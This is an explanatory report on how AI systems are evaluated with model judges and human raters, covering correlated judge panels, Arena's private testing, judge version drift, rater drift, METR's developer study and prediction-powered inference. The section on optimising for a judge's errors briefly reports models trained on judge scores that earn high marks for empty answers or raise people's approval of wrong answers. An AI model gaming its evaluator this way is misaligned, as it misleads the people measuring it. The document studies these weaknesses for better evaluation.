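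An outside check would need a random sample of work records from both months and the rule for weighting them, since counting tasks and counting hours could give very different shares. People from outside the company would then rate the sample without AI help and without seeing the model's ratings or the month. A model from another developer could rate the same records as an additional test. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other labs could produce the same index with third-party validation.

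Anthropic's own staff would not adequately replace outside raters. In May 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. More recently, employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

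Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators in the company, and METR has already had extensive access. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). This estimate measures the speed of improvement, not the share of work that Claude leads, so it doesn't confirm the 26%. Readers also can't verify the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, citing confidential information that could help other developers.

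Outside access can still change a conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Other judges, panels and human checks

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family than the systems being tested. This keeps the judge from grading its own outputs, but it doesn't prevent preference leakage or mistakes that models from several developers share. Repeating the evaluation with a second outside judge can reveal that the winner depends on the judge, but it can't rule out a bias that both judges share.

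*LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judging panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single leading model on several datasets, at up to a seventh of the cost. Panels work because the judges' individual peculiarities cancel out, so they work less well the more errors the judges share.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much of a panel's apparent strength remains. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which sounds modest. But for n judges with equally correlated errors, the standard formula is

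effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r),

where r is the correlation. With n = 10 and r = 0.21, the result is 3.5, the number that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be worth only 4.6 independent ones, and no panel could exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

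The formula describes the random part of the error. If all the judges favour the same system, adding more judges or rating more answers won't reduce the bias.

In the NUS study, all 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had caught 20% of it independently, all of them would have missed about 4% (0.80¹⁴). No voting rule could recover the 26%, because no judge flagged any of those items. Majority voting caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because a majority can reject an item only if most judges recognise the problem.

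Jain, Ahmed and colleagues did better with a veto, which rejected feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges called it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback. After the researchers repaired missing verdicts, it reduced the largest error in a system's overall score from 4.8 points under majority voting to 2.8. But they chose the threshold of four using the same expert labels, and the error was small partly because the veto also wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback, which offset much of the invalid feedback it let through. If only 70% of a system's feedback were valid, the same error rates would produce a score of about 88%.

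Some evaluators still treat agreement between judges as reassurance. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a single judge, Qwen3.5-397B, and checked it by having four models from different companies, including Qwen, grade the same 300 conversations. Pairs of judges disagreed on 10–22% of the conversations, which the paper attributes to ambiguous conversations rather than bias in any one judge. The check is good evidence that replacing Qwen with one of the other three would change few verdicts, but it can't detect a bias that all four share.

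Only people can provide that check, and their ratings should go to the pairs of systems with smaller measured leads. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of the comparisons between two systems, the formula for the measured lead shows that a lead above 20 points identifies the right winner, apart from sampling error. Within a pair, the human sample has to include items on which the model judges are unanimous. Sending people only the items on which judges disagree, as Jain, Ahmed and colleagues suggest for future work, would have missed the 26% of invalid feedback that all 14 judges failed to catch.

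Systems that people rate almost equally need the most human ratings to tell apart. Confirming that people prefer one system by 52% to 48% takes at least 2,400 independent comparisons at the usual significance level, more than GDPval collects for each model. An evaluator who can't collect that many should report the two systems as tied.

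## Why a validated evaluation stops being valid over time

A check against human ratings applies to the systems, judge and raters involved, and all three can change afterwards. OpenAI compared its GDPval grader with experts using outputs from 2025 models, so the agreement it found may not hold for newer models.

A validated evaluation can lose validity when developers optimise their systems for the judge's scores, or when the judge model or the raters' standards change. Fresh human ratings can expose errors caused by optimisation or a new judge, but they can't make old and new ratings comparable if the raters' standards have shifted. People may also become unwilling to work without AI, and if many refuse, an evaluator may be unable to collect representative human ratings.

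### Optimising for a judge's errors

Suppose a translation system produces ten versions of a sentence and submits the one that scores highest on an automatic metric, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation. The winning version is probably better than average, but it is also likely to be one that the metric overrates. If the metric's errors are independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, then

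real gain / measured gain = r²,

where r is the correlation between the metric's scores and the true quality of the ten versions.

For example, suppose quality and the metric's errors each have a standard deviation of 3 points, which makes r about 0.71. The best-scoring of ten versions will on average score 6.5 points above a typical one but be only 3.3 points better. Now suppose a rival system doesn't select its outputs, and its translations are 5 points better than the first system's typical version. The rival would still lead by 1.7 points in human ratings but trail by 1.5 points on the metric.

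The metric is as accurate as before, but its errors now favour one of the two systems, because that system now outputs the translations that the metric overrates.

Training a system on a judge's scores can damage the judge's validity more than using the scores only for selection, because the system may learn to write answers unlike any that the evaluator used to validate the judge. Researchers have shown that model judges can give high scores to answers with no content. Human raters can be misled too. Wen and colleagues found that training a model raised people's approval of its wrong answers.

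Machine translation researchers have dealt with this problem for years. WMT, the field's main annual conference, runs a competition in which teams translate the same texts. In August 2025, the organisers published an early ranking based on automatic metrics so that teams could describe their systems in time for the conference. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking may favour systems that re-rank their own translations. Some of these systems use quality estimation, in which a model scores each candidate without a reference translation. Others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to all the others, often according to a metric. The organisers said human evaluation, which they considered more reliable, would replace the early ranking.

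Their warning gives the likely direction of the bias but not its size. The bias matters most when systems are close in quality, because even a small error can change their ranking. Such changes are more likely with easy texts, since most good systems translate them well. The official report by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

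Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every system in the 2026 competition and that the organisers would not use automatic metrics to reduce the number. This removes a less obvious source of bias. If organisers use a metric to choose which systems people rate, they may exclude a system that the metric underrates, and the human ranking will then reflect the metric's mistake.

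### Private testing on Arena

Arena's scores come from human votes, but developers can optimise for voters too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they disclose this. They found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names without having to publish the results. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

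A developer who publishes only the best-scoring of several variants can gain because that variant was lucky with its voters or because it really appeals to them more.

To measure how much chance affects a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the result is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from the noise.

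The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrive.

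Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck. If each of 50 identical models received 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of each score would be about 6 points, and the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average. But the figure leaves out the gain from finding a variant that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

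Arena sees this second kind of gain as a benefit because testing helps developers find their best model. The company, then called LMArena, described helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" as good. This view is reasonable if the score is meant to measure what Arena's visitors like, but less so if a business uses the ranking to judge which model will do its work best.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena differed from the publicly available one. Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the publicly available version to the site and changed its rules.

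Developers can also train on the conversations that Arena shares with them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard consists of 500 fixed prompts scored by a model judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had relied on a reported 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena scores, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model trained to do well on one will improve equally on the other. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly raise a model's Arena-Hard score, but not how much it would raise its Arena score.

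### Style corrections and Arena's rules in 2026

Arena tries to separate voters' taste in style from their other reasons for preferring an answer. In its simplest form, this kind of correction adds a measured feature of each answer, such as its length, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = exp(β_i + γ·x_i) / (exp(β_i + γ·x_i) + exp(β_j + γ·x_j)).

Here x is the feature and γ is its effect on voters, estimated from the votes. The correction lowers the strength score, β, of a model that wins only because it writes longer answers. It works only for features that Arena measures, so a developer could still raise a model's score through others, such as a flattering tone. It can also overcorrect, since longer answers are sometimes better.

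Style also affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. After noticing this in August 2025, the company returned the search ranking to the formula without a style correction while it studied the difference.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants before release and receive the results privately. Developers can withdraw unreleased models from testing, but not public ones. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score, limit how many variants can be tested at a time (to three, for example), and publish a list of retired models. In the policy, Arena commits only to the list.

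The main safeguard is a "preliminary" label for any model that developers tested anonymously before release. The label remains until the model has collected enough new votes. This rule is stricter than the one Arena planned in its first reply to the critics, which would have applied the label only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel.

New votes remove the benefit of luck, because a variant that was lucky in testing is unlikely to be as lucky again. A variant that did well by suiting voters' tastes will keep that advantage if the new voters share those tastes, as they probably do. To find out whether a model is also better at something else, such as giving accurate medical advice, an evaluator needs ratings from people who can judge that.

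### New versions of a judge

A score can also change because the judge's developer has released a new version. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that companies may update a model or withdraw an old version without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an earlier evaluation. It recommends revalidating model judges at regular intervals.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect of such changes on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Twelve models graded each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table compares five older models with their successors and gives each model's correlation with the human grades, which came from websites that correct practice essays.

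| Older and newer judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

A school that switched its essay judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its pupils' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. The school could not have detected this from the correlations, because a shift that affects all essays equally leaves correlation unchanged. By that measure, every new judge was at least as good as the old one. A version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

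Sunkavalli also lost access to one judge, Sonnet 4, between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, so the English results don't include it. An evaluator in the same position couldn't score new systems with the old judge and would have to rescore the old systems with a new one, which is possible only if the evaluator has kept their outputs.

Re-scoring a fixed set of answers can reveal a change in how a judge scores without new human ratings. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. With human grades for 100 essays, an evaluator could also remove the average shift. This adjustment reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160, but the new judge would still disagree with people about individual essays.

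A new version of a judge model can also rank the same items differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals (220 for Qwen and Gemma, 300 for Mistral). They also gave each judge 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals and measured the gap between its scores for the two groups.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
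|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score (standard deviations) | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, before and after | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The 59% turnover in the top 30% is not far from chance, since picking at random would change about 70% of the old selection. The new version still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so a user who read only these comments might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On a set of code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad.

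The updated Qwen and Gemma models separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the earlier versions did, so they may well be better judges. But they also replaced more than a third of the top group. Some of that turnover is random, because the judges' answers varied a little between runs. Even so, an update can make a judge more accurate and still make its scores impossible to compare with old ones.

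An evaluator can correct a uniform shift in scores by adding or subtracting a constant. This can't restore the old order if two proposals that once tied now have different scores, and it doesn't help when nearly all scores are equal. Zhang and Yang therefore propose testing each new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items. The evaluator looks first for a loss of distinct scores, then for changes in order, and finally for a shift in the average. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the test also gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

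The scoring can change even if the model being evaluated doesn't. To imitate a silent update to the judge, *Who Drifted* (2026) told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when in doubt. When scores fall, an evaluator has to establish whether the systems got worse or the judge got stricter. If a fixed set of old answers also scores lower, the judge has changed.

Arena made such a change openly in October 2026. One of its rankings measures how often AI agents make mistakes when they run commands on a computer. Arena replaced its simple rules for detecting these mistakes with a model judge and changed how it calculates the score, which shifted many models' scores. It explained its reasons and said it would publish older results recalculated by the new method, so that they can be compared with newer ones.

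Freezing the judge avoids these problems, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can do it. But as systems improve, a frozen judge has to grade new kinds of answers. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on answers from the more capable OpenAI models. Some evaluators train their own judges and can retrain them on newer answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on answers from stronger models graded older, weaker answers about as well as judges trained on those older answers. Retraining therefore needn't make a judge worse at scoring older systems, although individual scores may still change.

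### Changes in the raters

Human raters also change. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters became more accurate with practice. Such changes are hard to notice when raters are as inconsistent as the unassisted translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study.

Exposure to AI writing could shift raters' standards more systematically. People who read chatbot answers every day may come to expect headings and bullet points and mark down answers without them, or they may tire of the style and mark down answers that use it. They may also get better at recognising a particular model, which would weaken blinding. Any of these changes would affect ratings even from people who never use AI while rating. There is very little direct evidence, and it isn't clear whether exposure makes people more or less favourable to AI writing.

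The closest evidence that exposure to models changes raters' taste comes from Arena, which since March 2026 has turned 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that voters favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies, perhaps because they had become used to its style. But a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began, so the result doesn't prove that exposure changed the voters' taste. The effect also arose within single conversations, whereas the changes that would affect a benchmark happen over years.

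Evaluators still validate new judges against old preferences. In 2026, Norman and colleagues used MT-Bench, whose human votes date from 2023. A judge that matches those votes reproduces what people preferred when chatbots were new to many of them. We don't know whether people would vote the same way today.

The group of raters can change even if the individual people in it don't. Arena's video ranking used to include votes from a wider community on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on videos that others had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote. That person knows best what they wanted, but the new votes measure something slightly different from the old ones.

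In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from converted chats in its main rankings. These chats contain longer and harder requests and more programming. Arena corrected for the advantage of related models and for a tendency to favour the answer on the left. It described no adjustment for the different mix of requests, though it expected scores to shift only slightly.

Models removed from Arena keep scores based on earlier votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each model one fixed strength, so it can compare a retired model with a new one through opponents that both have faced. If voters or their requests have changed in the meantime, this indirect comparison can be misleading.

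Having current raters judge some old answers again shows how much changes in rating standards affect comparisons between systems. Suppose raters passed 60% of one system's answers in 2024, and different raters pass 66% of a newer system's answers in 2026. If the 2026 raters pass only 54% of the old answers, the newer system leads by 12 points under current standards, not 6.

Fresh ratings repair the comparison between the two systems, but they don't show which standard is right. In a preference test, the evaluator usually wants to know current opinion, so fresh ratings are enough. But if raters are supposed to check whether medical advice is safe, a more lenient standard may be a mistake, and fresh ratings will repeat that mistake, which only an independent answer key could reveal.

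### When people won't work without AI

Measuring the effect of AI assistance requires a group that works without it. METR had difficulties with such a group when it studied how AI tools affect programmers' speed. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects and submitted them to METR, which randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

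This time, the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new participants took 4% less. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new participants. METR considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

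More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to participate. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the experiment, the average saving on the remaining 70 is only 17%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for those 70 tasks, but the experiment doesn't measure the saving on the other 30.

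Participants were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one participant finished none of those tasks. The finished tasks were therefore no longer randomly split between work with and without AI. If participants gave up on the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. It attributes the problem mainly to the developers' higher expectations of AI, but it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The experiment can't separate the two causes. If pay was the main one, a larger budget would solve much of the problem.

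METR is now changing its methods. It may run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or assign fixed tasks so that developers can't choose which ones to submit. It has also considered having each developer work either always or never with AI. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to join if they could be assigned to work without AI.

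METR's experiment measured working time, and nobody seems to have shown the same effect for ratings. Evaluators normally choose a benchmark's items, so raters can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. But raters can still turn down the job, abandon difficult items or secretly use a chatbot. The risk is probably greatest for long expert ratings such as those on GDPval.

Suppose 40% of the experts in a field refuse to rate without AI. If they did rate unaided, they would give 60% of their votes to system A and the rest to system B, while the other experts would give A 45%. Across the whole field, A would win 51% to 49%, but an evaluator who can recruit only the willing experts will find that B wins 55% to 45%.

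## Correcting model ratings with a small set of human ratings

Unassisted human ratings are expensive and may become harder to collect, yet many evaluators use the few they have only to check a model judge. If the judge agrees with people often enough on a small sample, evaluators set the human ratings aside and rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026) criticises this practice in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* because it leaves the judge's errors in the final score.

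Such errors can put systems in the wrong order. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) graded ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Although 79% of Llama's answers were correct, the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one. An evaluator who keeps using the human ratings can estimate the judge's average error on each system and subtract it from that system's score.

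### Estimating and removing the average error

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few reliable measurements. In a benchmark, the model judge rates all of a system's answers and people rate a random subset. The evaluator calculates how far the judge's average is from the human average on that subset, and subtracts the difference from the judge's overall score:

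θ̂ = (1/N)·Σ f(x_i) − (1/n)·Σ [f(x_j) − y_j].

Here θ̂ is the estimated share of answers that people would pass. The first sum covers the N answers that only the judge rated, and f(x_i) is its rating of answer i (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The second sum covers the n answers that both rated, and y_j is the human rating of answer j. The variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = σ²_f / N + σ²_(f−y) / n,

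where σ²_f is the variance of the judge's ratings and σ²_(f−y) is the variance of the difference between the judge's rating and the human one. The standard error is the square root of this sum, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

The interval still contains the true value about 95% of the time when the judge is inaccurate, but it is wider. This holds only if the human-rated answers are a random sample of the same system's answers and the judge wasn't tuned on those human ratings, since tuning would make its measured error too small. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator", as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out.

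Suppose a judge rates 10,000 answers, both the judge and people rate another 400, and the verdicts have the same proportions as in the 100-answer table. The judge passes 80% of the 10,000. Among the 400, it passes 56 answers that people fail and fails 16 that people pass, so its average error is (56 − 16)/400, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this error from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 70%, which is the human pass rate.

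The difference f − y is 1 on 14% of answers, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17. The judge's own ratings have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore

√(0.16/10,000 + 0.17/400) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The 400 human ratings alone would have given 70% with a standard error of 2.3 points. Matching 2.1 points without the judge would take about 476 human ratings, so the 10,000 model ratings are worth only about 76 human ones.

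A refined version gets more out of the same judge by trusting it less. It takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average, with weight λ on the corrected estimate. Dorner and colleagues give the weight that minimises the variance:

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N)·σ²_f],

where Cov(y, f) is the covariance of the human and model ratings. In the example this is 0.10/(1.04 × 0.16) ≈ 0.60. The standard error falls to 1.9 points, and the judge is now worth about 160 human ratings.

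### How many human ratings a judge can save

Adding more model ratings would barely help in this example, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can multiply the value of the human ratings by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. For the 100-answer table, ρ² is about 0.30 and the limit is 1.42. Even with unlimited model ratings, 400 human ratings would be worth no more than about 570.

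Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human ratings needed. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human ratings without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

The proof makes four assumptions. Both people and the judge give one of two ratings, such as pass or fail. The judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score. The evaluator picks the answers for human rating uniformly at random. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions.

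High agreement with human raters doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a new system gives 900 good answers out of 1,000, and the judge's verdicts are also correct on 900. If its 100 mistakes are split evenly between missed failures and false alarms, only 50 of the 100 answers it flags are real failures. Combining its ratings with 400 human ratings then gives an estimate about as precise as 500 human ratings alone would. A judge that caught all 100 failures but wrongly flagged another 100 answers would do better, but would still multiply the effective number of human ratings by only 1.8.

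The limit matters most for the newest systems, because they may be better than any available judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could in theory multiply the value of human ratings by four. But as systems make fewer mistakes, the judge has to improve as quickly to keep the same advantage.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on real data from MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probability for each answer, instead of a yes or no, increased the saving somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for the weaker Llama 3 70B but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge and system that meet its assumptions.

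Automated judges don't necessarily save more human work on benchmarks that fall outside the assumptions. In a pairwise comparison, a system's score is its win rate, which can be near 50% even for an excellent system, so most judges will agree with people more often than the system wins. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Ignoring ties and assuming that the grader and the experts each prefer the model's work half the time, this agreement rate implies a correlation of about 0.31 and a ρ² of about 0.10, so the grader would save about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 hours that experts spend on each model.

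Evaluators can save more human ratings when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when they have enough data to train a specialised judge. They can also group the answers by how reliable the judge is and sample each group separately. But Dorner and colleagues found that, for leading models, a judge rarely more than doubled the value of the human ratings even then.

### Choosing the number of human ratings in advance

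Kim uses the same mathematics to plan a two-stage study. The model judge rates every item, then people rate a random sample. The estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly, because the evaluator sets each item's chance of being sampled and so knows it exactly.

Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, N the total number of items, and n the number that people have to rate. Kim's formula can be rearranged as

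n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N).

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human ratings (n*) without a judge, and a pilot study gives a ρ² of 0.7. With 2,000 model ratings, it would need only 65 human ratings. Additional model ratings help less and less, because the number of human ratings needed cannot fall below n*·(1 − ρ²), which here is 200 × 0.3 = 60.

A ρ² of 0.7 is optimistic for a leading system. With the judge from the 100-answer table, the same study would need about 145 human ratings. If the judge is no more accurate than the system and both give pass-or-fail ratings, the study would need at least 100 human ratings, no matter how many items the judge rates.

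Overestimating ρ² in the pilot can therefore make the study less precise than planned. If the evaluator assumes a value of 0.7 and collects 65 human ratings, but the true value is 0.5, the study will be as precise as one with about 126 human ratings instead of the intended 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying several plausible ones.

The evaluator can also have people rate more of the items on which the judge is unreliable. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design with the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Kim contrasts this with a design that needs 195, but that design has people rate mostly items from the group where the judge is reliable. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 human ratings, so the realistic saving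 is around 7%. In Kim's wider comparison, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge was very good on one group and nearly useless on the other, and was barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

Kim describes the framework as the first principled way to choose the number of human labels. But *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also derives formulas for how many reliable labels a study needs alongside a given number of predictions.

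### Certifying a system with an imperfect judge

Sometimes an evaluator needs a decision more than an estimate, such as whether a system fails rarely enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above a tolerated limit α, and certifies the system only if there is strong evidence against that assumption.

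People rate a small set of answers, which the evaluator uses to estimate two error rates. TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If the system failed exactly at the limit, the judge would flag a share

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

of its answers. The evaluator then subtracts a safety margin to allow for chance. For a 5% risk of certifying a system at the limit, the judge's flag rate has to be below

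α′ − 1.645·√[α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n_1 + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n_0],

where n_J is the number of answers that only the judge rated, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of failures and good answers in the human-rated set. The last two terms under the root cover the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Suppose the evaluator tolerates a 35% failure rate and tests the system from the earlier example, which fails 30% of the time. In the 100-answer table, the judge flags 16 of 30 failures (53%) and 4 of 70 good answers (6%). If the system failed 35% of the time, the judge would flag 22.4% of its answers. With 10,000 model ratings and 400 human ones, the safety margin lowers the certification threshold to 19.3%. The judge flags 20% of the system's answers, so the system narrowly misses certification.

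Yet the 400 human ratings alone would have been enough to certify the system. Human raters failed 30% of those answers, below the 31.1% limit for a test that doesn't use the judge. Prediction-powered inference would also have certified the system. Feng and colleagues' test did worse here because it uses the human ratings only to measure the judge's error rates, and doesn't count the failures people found as direct evidence about the system.

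Feng and colleagues' analysis predicts such cases. They derive how good a judge has to be for the test to beat human ratings alone, and the judge in this example falls well short. A judge that flagged 95% of failures and 3% of good answers would easily be good enough. In their experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, prediction-powered methods also usually detected acceptable systems more often. They defend their approach mainly as a way to diagnose a judge, because it shows separately how many failures the judge misses and how many good answers it wrongly flags.

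They also measure the "Oracle Gap", the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates. If the evaluator in the example knew those rates exactly, the threshold would be 21.7% and the system would pass. But rates measured on earlier systems may not apply to a new one.

Feng and colleagues say the protection against false certification is guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem allows some excess risk that shrinks as the samples grow. The approximation is least reliable when failures are rare, as is common in safety testing. If a system fails 1% of the time, 400 human ratings will contain only about four failures for estimating how often the judge catches them.

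*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, aims to make better use of small human samples. It estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human ratings make plausible. This can bias the estimate slightly, so the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved does not apply, but it also makes the estimate less variable. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

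### When some of the human ratings come from a model

All these methods treat the human ratings as correct, and Kim states that the framework doesn't handle unreliable raters. Random, careless errors that favour neither passing nor failing add noise but can leave the average roughly right. Ratings copied from a model do more damage because they contain the errors the evaluator wants to remove.

Let θ be the share of answers that people would pass and B the judge's average error, so the judge passes a share θ + B. Suppose that a share c of the supposedly human ratings are copies of the judge's own, spread evenly over the answers. On each of those answers, the judge and the "human" agree, so the measured error is zero. The average measured error is therefore (1 − c)·B, and subtracting it from the judge's score gives

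(θ + B) − (1 − c)·B = θ + c·B.

If raters copy a share c of their ratings from the judge, the corrected estimate keeps that share of the judge's error, B. In the running example, B is 10 points, so if raters copied 30% of their ratings, the estimate settles at 73% instead of 70%.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces the random error but leaves the three-point bias unchanged, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. The table assumes 10,000 model ratings and 30% copying throughout.

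| Ratings collected as human | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval contains the true 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1–79.9% | 86% |
| 400 | 69.5–76.5% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 71.1–74.9% | 12% |
| 6,400 | 71.8–74.2% | 0.1% |

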